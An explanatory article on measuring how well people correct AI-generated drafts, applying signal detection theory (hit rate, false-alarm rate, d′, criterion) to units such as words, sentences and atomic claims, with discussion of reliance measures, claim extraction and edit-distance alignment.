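# Scoring human corrections of AI drafts unit by unit with signal detection theory

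## What the score measures and why whole-draft measures fall short

A person who asks an AI system for a letter, a summary or a piece of code usually gets back a draft that is partly right. They keep most of it, change some of it and pass the result on. Unit-by-unit scoring measures how well they edited. The scorer divides the draft into pieces, such as lines, sentences or single factual claims, and decides whether each piece was right originally and whether it is right in the final version. The counts give two numbers, one for how well the editor's changes separated wrong pieces from right ones and one for how readily the editor made changes.

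The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for perception experiments and David Green and John Swets set out in a standard 1966 book. The other parts of the procedure come from research on how translators correct machine output, the scoring of grammar correction, and studies of how people rely on AI advice. No single paper seems to describe the whole procedure for edited drafts.

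### Four outcomes and two rates

For example, a ten-sentence draft briefing about a bridge might make twenty factual claims, of which sixteen are right and four are wrong. The editor fixes three of the wrong claims and leaves the fourth unchanged. Of the right claims, the editor makes one wrong by changing an opening date that was already correct, rewords four without making them less true, and leaves eleven unchanged.

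Signal detection theory has a name for each of these results. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes, introduces them through a radiologist who looks for a tumour in a scan. If there is a tumour and the doctor says yes, that is a hit; if there is one and the doctor says no, a miss. A yes when there is no tumour is a false alarm, and a no when there is none is a correct rejection. In a draft, an error takes the place of the tumour. The bridge briefing then comes out like this:

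| | Right in the final version | Wrong in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the draft (4 claims) | 3 hits | 1 miss |
| Right in the draft (16 claims) | 15 correct rejections | 1 false alarm |

The four reworded claims are correct rejections because they were right before the rewording and stayed right after it. Scoring by sentence instead of by claim would change the counts, since one sentence can contain both a right claim and a wrong one.

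Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong claims that the editor repaired, which is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right claims that the editor spoiled, which is 1 out of 16, or 0.0625. Each rate has its own denominator. McMaster University's teaching notes likewise divide hits by the number of trials with a signal and false alarms by the number without one. Separate denominators matter for drafts because right claims usually far outnumber wrong ones. If an editor misses every error in a draft that is 95% correct and spoils nothing, the final text is still 95% correct, and only the hit rate of zero shows that the editor fixed none of the errors.

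Signal detection theory carries over to editing AI drafts fairly easily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, consider it applicable in any area of psychology where people must tell two types of stimuli apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch an AI system for inaccurate or unfair outputs. But the radiologist only has to say yes, whereas an editor has to find the error and correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates these requirements into monitoring and intervention, and describes only monitoring as a signal detection task. A hit in an edited draft requires both. An editor who spots a wrong date and replaces it with another wrong date has detected the problem but still scores a miss, so a low hit rate may reflect poor attention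 or poor knowledge of the subject.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Neither rate means much alone. An editor could reach a hit rate of 1 by rewriting everything, or a false-alarm rate of 0 by touching nothing. Signal detection theory therefore uses separate measures for how well someone can tell the two kinds of item apart and how readily they say yes in general.

Each claim arouses some suspicion in the editor. Wrong claims arouse more on average, but some look plausible, and some right claims look odd. Plotted along a line, the levels of suspicion for right claims form one bell curve, and those for wrong claims form a second, overlapping curve further along. The editor changes any claim that falls beyond some cut-off on the line. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a study of people working with automated classifiers, uses the simplest version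 of this model, in which both curves are normal and equally wide. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is then the distance between the two means in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the editor cannot tell wrong claims from right ones.

Nobody can see the curves, but the two rates fix where the cut-off falls on each of them. The tool for this is the z-transform, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In the example, 6.25% of right claims lie beyond the cut-off, which therefore sits 1.534 standard deviations above their mean. Of the wrong claims, 75% lie beyond it, so the same cut-off sits 0.674 standard deviations below their mean. The distance between the means is the sum of the two, which gives the formula that the University of Birmingham prints in its course notes:

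d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.674 − (−1.534) ≈ 2.21

The second number, the criterion c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the two means:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2 = −(0.674 − 1.534) / 2 ≈ 0.43

An editor with a positive c has a cut-off beyond the midpoint and tends to leave claims alone, while one with a negative c tends to change them.

Small changes in a low false-alarm rate can change d′ considerably. The McMaster notes use a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, which give a d′ of 1.96. The bridge briefing has the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate less than four percentage points lower, but its d′ is 2.21.

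The criterion is needed to distinguish editors who have the same sensitivity, because d′ alone would show no difference between them. Suppose a second editor also has a d′ of 2.21 but a criterion of −0.43, the opposite of the first editor's. The rates become H = 0.94 and F = 0.25. Over many drafts like this one, the second editor would repair an average of 3.75 of the four errors but spoil an average of four of the sixteen right claims. The final version would hold 15.75 right claims on average, slightly fewer than the sixteen the AI supplied. Someone who counted only repaired errors would still prefer the second editor.

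Counting the errors that remain measures the text well but the editing poorly, because the count depends only on repairs minus spoiled claims. The first editor's final version has eighteen right claims out of twenty, so it is 90% correct, up from 80%. An editor who repairs two errors and spoils nothing also reaches 90%, as does one who repairs all four and spoils two. The Birmingham notes give a second formula that distinguishes these editors, 0.5 + (H − F)/2, which is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. It gives 0.75 for the editor with two repairs, 0.84 for the one with three and 0.94 for the one with four. It is also easier to use here than d′, since z has no finite value at a rate of 0 or 1. The final accuracy of 90% doesn't help in choosing among the three editors, because the choice depends on how much harm a surviving error does and how much a new one does.

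### Measures built for advice that one accepts or rejects

Researchers who study human reliance on AI use different terms for much the same mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond what its capabilities warrant, for instance by accepting an incorrect output. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct output. In an edited draft, a miss is a sign of overreliance on a single unit, and a false alarm is a sign of underreliance. The bridge editor over-relied on one in four wrong claims and under-relied on one in sixteen correct claims.

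The match is close but not exact. When an answer can only be yes or no, rejecting a correct answer always produces a wrong one. An editor, however, can replace a correct sentence with another correct sentence, which does not count as an error. An editor can also reject a wrong claim but fail to fix it, which counts as a miss even though the editor plainly did not trust the draft at that point.

Most existing measures of reliance come from experiments with a simpler task. A person judges, for example, whether a review is genuine or deceptive, then sees the AI's verdict, then judges again. Psychologists call the arrangement a judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies of AI advice and found that 20 of them collected a first answer before showing the advice. The measures in common use are these:

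| Measure | Calculation | Needs a first answer | Needs to know what was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | no | no |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ cases where the first answer differed from it | yes | no |
| Weight of advice | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) | yes | no |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | cases that ended right ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right | yes | yes |
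| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | cases that ended right ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong | yes | yes |

Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. A person who guesses that a bridge is 400 metres long, hears 500 from the AI and settles on 475 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The last two rows are the ratios that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces them. Both are needed because a person can do well on one and badly on the other. Someone who always follows the AI, for example, scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

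A person whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed its advice or may have already held that answer. The agreement fraction doesn't distinguish these cases, but recording the person's first answer does. Schemmer and colleagues therefore drop every case where the first answer already matches the advice. Of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong (first answer, advice, final answer), only the four that begin with a disagreement count towards their ratios.

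Someone who edits a draft gives no first answer. The editor of the bridge briefing did not write their own version before seeing the AI's, and asking them to do so would remove most of the reason for having a draft. It would not help much anyway, since their version would make different claims in a different order, and many of the AI's twenty claims would have no counterpart. The switch fraction, the weight of advice and both ratios need a first answer, so they can't be calculated here. The lack of a first answer also limits the unit-level score, and I see no way around this. When the fourth error survives in the bridge briefing, nobody can tell from the draft and the edited version whether the editor trusted the draft or already held the same false belief.

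Raees and Papangelis count ten studies with the same weakness, which check only whether people followed right advice and declined wrong advice.

The other obstacle is that the draft is partly right. If the whole briefing is treated as a single piece of advice, accepting it would be overreliance, because of the four errors, and rejecting it would be underreliance, because of the sixteen right claims. The editor did neither. The agreement fraction for this one decision is zero because the final version differs from the draft, and it would also be zero if the editor had only moved a comma.

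Ibrahim and colleagues make this argument more generally. They write that agreement and switch fractions require an answer that is simply right or wrong, while the "unit of reliance" on a language model varies across tokens (words or fragments of words), sentences and topics. A user may trust the direction of a text but doubt a particular fact in it. For such outputs, they propose comparing the text before and after by normalised edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. They also propose measuring similarity of meaning at several levels and "component-level acceptance".

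That last proposal is the closest to the unit-level score, though Ibrahim and colleagues only list it without developing it. It tracks which components people accept but does not measure whether the components are correct. For a separate problem, fluent text that sounds better than it is, they suggest running studies with planted errors and plotting how often people rely on outputs against how often the outputs are right. Combining the two suggestions would mean recording whether each component was right and whether the person accepted it, which gives the table of four outcomes.

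Two of their other objections apply to the unit-level score as much as to the older measures. Career guidance and emotional support have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, so there are no errors to count. Many people also go back and forth with the model instead of editing a single draft, which spreads its influence over many turns. The score suits a draft that the model delivers all at once, on a subject where someone other than the editor can judge what is right.

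### Measures of retained text

A computer can calculate edit distance and similarity from the two texts alone, with no judge, but these measures don't distinguish repairs from damage. In the bridge briefing, the editor changed eight claims (three repairs, one spoiled date, four rewordings) and left twelve alone, so retention, the share of claims left unchanged, was 60%. Another editor might harmlessly reword eight right claims and repair nothing, and a third might spoil all eight. Retention would still be 60%, but the three final versions would contain eighteen, sixteen and eight right claims respectively. Counting words instead of claims can be worse, since changing one digit in a date may repair the draft's most serious error but barely change the score.

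Another problem with similarity is that a response can resemble an AI suggestion its writer never saw. In Welzel and Vincent's *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people each wrote two responses to a short story by O. Henry, with an AI suggestion on screen for some responses and not for others. Welzel and Vincent then compared every response with the suggestion for its task, whether or not the writer had seen it. On a scale of meaning from −1 to 1, responses written without the suggestion averaged 0.642 and those written with it 0.676, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the resemblance came from writing about the same story. Overlap in vocabulary did rise, from 0.093 to 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1, at the edge of significance, and so did similarity of structure and sentiment. Welzel and Vincent say they measured adoption and not its effect on correctness.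 They could hardly have measured that effect, because they had checked beforehand that the suggestions contained no incorrect content.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital for sixteen weeks in 2024. For each patient message, the clinician saw a reply drafted by GPT-4 and chose to start from it or from a blank page. The clinicians sent 919 replies and started 529 (58%) from the draft. Of those 529, 227 (43%) kept more than 10% of the draft's text.

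The 10% line is a cutoff on BLEU-1, a machine-translation score for the overlap of single words. The researchers drew it partly to pick out clinicians who had opened the draft by accident and then deleted it, but it also catches replies that seem to have kept much of the draft. ROUGE-1 is a related score that the researchers describe as the percentage of words matching between draft and reply. The 302 replies below the line had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58, against 0.16 for replies begun from a blank page. The same replies therefore look almost wholly rewritten on BLEU-1 and more than half retained on ROUGE-1. A third measure, "words adjusted", is the difference in length between draft and reply as a percentage of the draft's length, so a clinician who replaced every word with another would score zero.

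Even if the 43% is sound, it doesn't show whether the clinicians kept the right parts. Those who discarded nearly everything may have been rejecting bad drafts or good ones, and those who kept a great deal may have kept the errors. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues nevertheless conclude that drafts can save drafting time "without compromising the final quality of the responses". A clinician handled every reply, which is some reassurance, but the researchers measured use, overlap and time, and had no independent judgement of whether the drafts or the replies were correct.

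In the one exchange they print, a patient asked about sending in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft said the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms and that it would be best to wait until then. The clinician rewrote the reply and advised waiting four weeks. The extra week may have corrected an error, made a correct instruction wrong, or merely reflected the doctor's preference, and the overlap scores would be the same in all three cases.

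## Dividing a draft into units

The scorer got a d′ of 2.21 for the bridge briefing by counting its twenty claims. Counting its ten sentences or 200 words instead would have given a different d′ for the same edits. Whichever unit the scorer uses, a judge must be able to call each one right or wrong, and each one must exist in the draft whether or not the editor changed it.

### Words, code lines and changed blocks

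Words are the easiest units to make, since a program can split a text at spaces and punctuation. Researchers who estimate the quality of machine translation often work this way, tagging each word OK or BAD. Words suit translation and proofreading, where many errors consist of one wrong word or ending. They suit factual prose less well, because a factual error can span several words. If a draft says that a footbridge "carries four lanes of traffic", no single word is the error, and an editor who replaces all five words would score five hits for one correction.

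Programmers usually compare two versions of a file line by line. A line works as a unit when it holds about one instruction. But a long instruction can run over several lines, and an automatic formatter can alter every line without changing what the program does. Blank lines and closing brackets add correct units that hardly anyone would make wrong. Two lines can also each be correct but in the wrong order, so that neither is clearly the wrong one.

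Comparison tools also group neighbouring changed lines into blocks. A block often reflects one intention of the editor, so blocks are convenient for reviewing edits, but they can't be the units for this score. They exist only where the editor changed something, so an overlooked error can't be counted as a miss, and correct code left unchanged can't be counted as a correct rejection. Two editors of the same draft would also be scored on different units.

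### Sentences

Software splits ordinary prose into sentences fairly reliably, but headings and lists need extra rules. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, mention the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources". It could be a recommendation or a report of what a company did, and a reader could tell which only from the line above the list.

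The main weakness of sentences as units is that they can be partly wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in short biographies written by ChatGPT. About 40% of those sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it didn't. If a scorer marks a mixed sentence wrong, an editor who fixes one of two errors in it gets no credit. A third label, "partly right", avoids this, but Min and colleagues warn that its definition may be subjective and lead annotators to disagree.

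Sentences are a reasonable choice for drafts that make one assertion at a time, such as a list of instructions.

### Atomic claims

Min and colleagues handled mixed sentences by splitting them into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, generated a list of facts for each biography, and human annotators revised it. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The FActScore is the share of supported facts, which was 58% for ChatGPT. The human labour cost about $4 per biography, and most later methods use a language model alone to do the splitting.

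Splitting can separate a claim from the context that gives it meaning. *VERISCORE* (2024) gives an example from FActScore's extraction method, which took "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty without identifying who "His" referred to. *CREDENCE* (2026) adds a check for this. When its program splits a sentence about Einstein's 1905 theory and his Nobel Prize, the second claim begins with "He", so the program flags it and restores the name.

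Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson propose, deals with context before it splits anything. It works in four stages:

1. It divides the text into sentences and attaches some of the surrounding text to each.
2. A language model drops sentences with nothing to verify and removes the unverifiable parts of the others.
3. The model looks for ambiguity, as in "They will update the policy next year", and asks whether readers would agree on one meaning given the context. If they wouldn't, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.
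4. The model writes standalone claims and puts inferred context in brackets, for example "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The third stage is a sensible precaution in fact-checking but a problem in scoring edits. An editor may well repair the ambiguous sentence, and the scorer would have no unit in which to record the repair. The scorer can instead keep such a sentence as a single unit.

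Even careful extraction loses some context. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find him opposing regulation of healthcare and call it false. To measure the problem, they checked claims twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible, searching for evidence separately each time. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts conflicted for between 11.5% and 13% of claims, depending on which of four extractors produced them. Some conflicts probably came from differences between the searches, not from missing context. A human judge who keeps the whole draft in view avoids most of this loss of context.

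Keeping the context inside the claim creates a different problem, because one wrong detail then makes the whole claim wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to avoid both problems by attaching qualifiers to a core fact. In the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding overseas departments, the core fact is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion. The core fact and each qualifier count as separate units, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units wrong, but the judge still sees all three together.

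A language model used as an extractor may also accidentally correct a wrong claim when restating it, and the unit then enters the table as right. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the model in the prompt to copy every claim exactly, however implausible. The same prompt limits the output to ten claims, which would leave out half of the bridge briefing. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) stores each claim beside the passage it came from, so that a scorer can find the claim in the draft.

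How often extraction goes wrong depends on the method and the material. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 manually checked segments. Five of these were slight changes of meaning, and correcting the faulty splits moved the average score by only 0.006. Metropolitansky and Larson found large differences between extractors. From the same chatbot answers, VeriScore produced 7,420 claims and DnD produced 27,717. VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details, while DnD's covered 92% but also included about four-fifths of the unverifiable ones.

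Part of the disagreement is unavoidable because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes two claims, one for each state, but an extractor could also list "California exists". Smaller claims also don't always make verification more accurate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model tended to accept multi-part claims on partial evidence, which favours splitting, while *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting removes context. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes conflicting results and suggests that splitting helps only when each small claim has its own matching evidence and a reliable label.

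### Annotated spans

An annotator can mark each wrong stretch of text, or span, without dividing the whole draft into units, and often labels the error's type and severity. Translation evaluators commonly work this way. A span can be one digit or two paragraphs, so this method suits errors of tone, logic or structure that cross sentence boundaries.

Annotators often disagree about where a span begins and ends. One might mark "1932" and another "opened in 1932", so the scorer needs a rule for treating overlapping marks as one error. If annotators mark only errors, the scorer can compute the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate, because no one has counted the correct spans that form its denominator.

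### The same edits at three sizes

In the bridge briefing, the four wrong claims lie in three sentences, and the claim that the editor missed shares a sentence with one that the editor repaired. The spoiled date is in a sentence that was entirely right. If each wrong claim comes down to one wrong word, the same edits give these scores:

| Unit | Wrong units repaired | Right units spoiled | d′ | c |
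|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Claim | 3 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 2.21 | 0.43 |
| Word | 3 of 4 | 1 of 196 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

The hit rate is the same whether the units are claims or words. The whole increase in d′ comes from the false-alarm rate, which falls from 6.25% to 0.5% because dividing the draft into words gives 196 right units instead of 16. Most of the extra units are words like "the" and "bridge", which no editor would think of making wrong, so they count as correct rejections but take no skill. They also raise the criterion, which makes the editor look much more reluctant to make changes.

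Splitting a draft into finer claims has the same effect. Suppose the extractor splits every claim in two, and each wrong claim yields one wrong unit and one right unit. The draft then has 4 wrong units and 36 right ones, and d′ rises to 2.59.

Scoring by sentence hides some of what the editor did. The repair in the half-wrong sentence earns no credit, so an editor who had repaired only the other two claims would also score 2 out of 3. If the spoiled date had been in one of the repaired sentences, that sentence would have been wrong both before and after editing, so the false alarm would have disappeared and the hit would have become a miss.

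Mammography has the same difficulty but uses a different rule. *Method and System for Image Analysis to Detect Cancer* (2019) lists four ways of counting detections: by patient, breast, image or lesion. If an image contains two lesions and the reader finds one, the score is 1/2 by lesion but 1/1 by image, because one detection is enough to count the image. That rule would give the briefing a hit rate of 3 out of 3 by sentence. A scorer who counts by sentence therefore has to say which rule applies. The stricter rule makes more sense for edited text, because a reader of the half-repaired sentence still gets a wrong fact.

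The same editing can give a d′ of 3.24 when scored by word and 1.50 when scored by sentence. No unit size gives the editor's true d′, so scores from studies that used different units aren't comparable.

### Units that depend on each other

One mistake can make several units wrong. Suppose a draft budget gives the cost of steel as 4 million instead of 3 million, which makes its total 1 million too high. If each figure is a separate unit, an editor who corrects both gets two hits for noticing one mistake, and an editor who notices nothing gets two misses.

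The scorer can group the steel figure and the total into one unit, which is correct only if both figures are correct. An editor who corrects the steel figure but forgets the total gets a hit and a miss if the figures are scored separately, but a single failed repair if they are grouped. The failed repair seems fair, since the budget no longer adds up. But if only the steel figure was wrong in the draft, the two should stay separate, because an editor who lowers the total to match would be introducing an error.

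A useful test is to group units if someone who knew the right answer for one would need no further information to correct the others. This also covers a fact that the draft repeats. If two of the bridge editor's three repairs corrected the same wrong length in two places, grouping them would lower the hit rate from 3/4 to 2/3 and d′ from 2.21 to 1.96. Liu and colleagues also count repeated units once. Their method extracts the club twice from a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won with Corinthians, so without this rule three pieces of information would count as four units.

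Grouping matters for correct units too, as when an editor renames a variable in code. If the variable appears on twelve lines and the editor renames it on all of them, line-by-line scoring counts one decision as twelve harmless edits. If the editor misses one line, the program may fail there. That line was correct in the draft and is now wrong, so it is a false alarm even though the editor never touched it. Treating the variable as one unit gives one harmless edit in the first case and one false alarm in the second.

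Claims can also depend on each other less directly. Some of the facts that Min and colleagues labelled irrelevant followed from an earlier unsupported fact. For example, a briefing might name the wrong engineer and then list three other bridges by that engineer. The list may be accurate, but it no longer belongs in the briefing once the name is corrected, so the name and the list should form one unit. Min and colleagues also found that accuracy fell towards the end of the biographies, and suggest that errors carried forward are part of the reason. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for questions about financial documents, treats all claims as independent. This makes the evidence for each claim easy to trace, but it would count the steel error twice.

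Grouping doesn't make the remaining units fully independent, because an editor may be tired or well informed throughout a draft. Statistical models for clustered data account for this dependence.

### Omissions

If the briefing should have given the bridge's weight limit but didn't, the draft has no unit to mark as wrong. An editor who adds the limit improves the text, but the counts in the table of four outcomes don't change.

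One remedy is to write a checklist of required content before anyone sees the draft and treat each item as a unit. If the draft lacks an item, that unit is wrong, and the corrector scores a hit by adding it correctly or a miss by leaving it out. Items that the draft already covers are ordinary units, and the scorer should count them only once. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) does something similar for answers to questions about data. It splits both the answer and a reference answer into small claims, keeps the reference claims that bear on the question, and pairs the two lists one to one. A reference claim without a partner is either missing from the answer or wrong in it.

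A checklist works well when something outside the draft determines what it must include, as with a safety notice or a hospital discharge letter. For an open-ended essay, the checklist would mostly reflect the taste of whoever wrote the checklist. Liu and colleagues leave completeness out of their score partly because a reference list introduces this kind of subjectivity.

The alternative is to report omissions separately, as the number filled out of the number found. Some evidence suggests that noticing what is missing is harder than noticing what is wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three language models reviewed answer keys with either two wrong entries added or two valid entries removed. They caught between 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% to 38% of the missing ones. The model that restored the most also proposed about five needless additions for every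 key that had nothing missing. The size of the gap may not be the same for human editors, because the study tested only models and the keys were short lists of words.

If people show a similar gap, scoring the two kinds of error together makes the hit rate depend on how many omissions a draft has. One unfilled omission would lower the bridge editor's hit rate from 3/4 to 3/5 and d′ to 1.79, even if the editor handled the existing text in the same way. Reporting the two separately is the better default, and a checklist can still supply the list of omissions.

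### Counting false alarms per draft

Radiologists long ago faced the problem of correct items that can't be counted. A mammogram may contain no lesions or several, and the reader marks whatever looks suspicious, so there is no list of healthy spots the reader correctly left unmarked. *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis* (Chakraborty, 2013) reviews the method developed for this problem, free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) analysis. The name "free-response" dates to a 1961 experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone in noise, without knowing how many tones would come.

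The method keeps the hit rate but replaces the false-alarm rate with a count per case:

lesion localisation fraction = lesions marked ÷ all lesions

non-lesion localisation fraction = false marks ÷ all cases

The first can't exceed 1, while *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of CT scans, points out that the second has no upper limit. For edited drafts, the corresponding numbers are the share of errors repaired and the number of harmful edits per draft. The bridge editor repaired 0.75 of the errors and made one harmful edit per draft. Dividing the correct text into smaller pieces wouldn't change either number.

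In *Chapter 25 Empirical plots* of his online textbook, Chakraborty says it is incorrect to estimate the number of correct items, for instance by dividing the area of an image by the area of a lesion. Lesions differ in size, some regions are more likely than others to contain one, and readers don't give every region equal attention. No one can observe how many healthy regions a reader considered and dismissed. The same objection applies to counting the 196 correct words in the briefing, because the editor didn't make 196 decisions.

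*Chapter 2 The FROC paradigm and visual search* compares this with a region-of-interest method, in which the researcher divides the image beforehand and the radiologist rates every region. Scoring by sentence or claim resembles the region-of-interest method, except that an editor gives no ratings. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure slightly different things.

d′ can't be calculated when harmful edits are counted per draft. An FROC curve needs a confidence rating for each mark to show how the results change as the standard for counting a mark becomes looser. Ordinary edits have no ratings, so they give only one point, which can't separate skill from readiness to make changes. Longer drafts also offer more opportunities for damage, so when lengths vary, harmful edits per 1,000 words is a fairer measure than harmful edits per draft.

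Free-response counting is the better choice when annotators have marked only the errors, or when most of the correct material is so obviously correct that no one would think to change it, as in a long program full of standard code. It also suits false statements that an editor adds, since the draft has no units for them. For form fields, table cells or a well-defined list of claims, ordinary units lose little and still allow d′ to be calculated.

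An experimenter can also get a denominator from matched controls. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether language models notice that an answer relies on an outdated clause, and pairs each planted fault with a matched correct answer. Its main score is the share of faults caught minus the share of matched correct answers flagged. Similarly, a researcher who plants five wrong dates in a draft could choose five correct dates in advance and calculate the false-alarm rate from those alone. This removes the easy correct rejections, but the rate misses any damage elsewhere in the draft, and with only five controls it changes in steps of 20 percentage points.

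### Choosing the unit in advance

A scorer who divides the draft with the edited version in view may cut more finely where the editor was busy, and every extra cut changes the score. Someone who knows the result can also choose the unit that flatters it. The following rules guard against both:

1. Use the smallest piece that can be wrong without its neighbours being wrong and that a judge can still understand. For factual prose this is usually the claim, for code a complete instruction, and for translation a word or a marked span.
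2. Divide the draft before opening any edited version, and use the same division for every editor.
3. Write down in advance which units form groups, what to leave out (greetings, headings, opinions) and how to treat half-wrong units. Settle the checklist of required content at the same time.
4. If a language model does the splitting, tell it to copy the wording exactly and to store the location of each claim. Then check a sample by hand for missing claims and changed meanings.
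5. Have a second person divide part of the draft without seeing the first division. If one finds twenty claims and the other finds forty, the instructions need more work before scoring starts.
6. Report the unit and the number of right and wrong units beside every d′. If there is time, repeat the calculation with a second unit, also chosen in advance, and report whether the editors keep the same order.

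If an edited version reveals an error in the draft that everyone had missed, the scorer should correct that unit's label for all editors and leave the unit boundaries unchanged.

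## Matching the draft to the edited version

Once the units are fixed, the scorer has to find each one in the final version or establish that it is gone. The alignment is the record of which part of the final version corresponds to which unit. Light editing causes few problems, but alignment is harder when the editor reorders, merges or rewrites sentences, and mistakes in it affect the score directly. In the bridge briefing, if the scorer fails to find one right claim that the editor moved and counts it as spoiled, the false-alarm rate doubles and d′ falls from 2.21 to 1.82.

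### Edit distance

Most comparison programs build on edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. Suppose an editor changes the draft sentence "The trial enrolled 240 adults in 2019" to "In 2021 the trial enrolled 240 adults". To find the distance, a program fills in a table with the draft's words down the side and the edited version's words along the top. Each cell holds the fewest edits needed to turn the draft up to that row into the edited version up to that column.

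| | (start) | In | 2021 | the | trial | enrolled | 240 | adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| trial | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| enrolled | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 240 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| adults | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| in | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2019 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

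The program calculates each cell's value by adding to the value of a neighbouring cell. A step down deletes a draft word and adds 1, and a step to the right inserts a new word and adds 1. A diagonal step adds 0 if the two words match, ignoring capitals, and 1 if one replaces the other. The program keeps the lowest total. For example, the cell where "The" meets "the" holds 2, because the only edits so far are inserting "In" and "2021".

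The bottom right cell gives the distance, 4. Retracing the steps that led to that cell gives the alignment: insert "In" and "2021", keep five words, and delete "in" and "2019".

But the editor changed only one fact. The alignment makes the harmless word "in" look deleted, and it doesn't match 2019 with 2021, the year that replaced it. If each word is a unit and 2021 is correct, a scorer who took the alignment literally would record the removal of one wrong word and one right word, and the second would count as a false alarm the editor didn't make.

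### Moved words and translation edit rate

Translators often change word order, so researchers who evaluate machine translation needed a measure that handles moves. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define translation edit rate (TER) as:

TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

TER counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts. A shift moves a run of neighbouring words any distance and counts as one edit. In the trial sentence, the edits are shifting "in" to the front, inserting "2021" and deleting "2019", which makes three edits for seven words, or 43%. Without the shift, the rate would be 57%.

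A person could make this change in two steps, by moving "in 2019" as a block and then changing the year. TER doesn't allow this, because shifted words must exactly match the words at their destination and the final version has no "2019". The restriction keeps the calculation manageable. Finding the best combination of shifts and other edits would still take far too long, so the program repeatedly makes the shift that most reduces the number of other edits, until no shift reduces it. The result is still unsatisfactory for scoring because the old year and the new one remain unconnected.

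TER also penalises a correct translation for using different words from the reference. The human-targeted version, HTER, avoids much of this. An annotator edits the machine's output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the program counts the edits between the output and the edited version. Snover and colleagues tested this on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated into English by two systems. The average edit rate was 49.6% with ordinary references and 33.5% with the edited versions.

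An edited AI draft is usually not an HTER reference, though it resembles one. Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to make as few edits as possible, then had other annotators correct the results. They report that scores are much higher when annotators don't try to minimise edits. Someone editing a draft for their own use has no reason to do so, and the edit rate between draft and final version therefore includes changes made to suit their taste as well as repairs.

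Most shifts in that study moved a single word by fewer than seven places. In *Relations between different types of post-editing operations, cognitive effort and temporal effort*, Popović, Lommel and colleagues (2014) also found that very long moves mattered little in translations from French to English and from English to Spanish. They used a program that sorts edited words into five types: changed word form, changed order, added omission, deleted addition and changed word choice. The separate label for order is useful to a scorer because it keeps a moved word from being counted as a repaired one.

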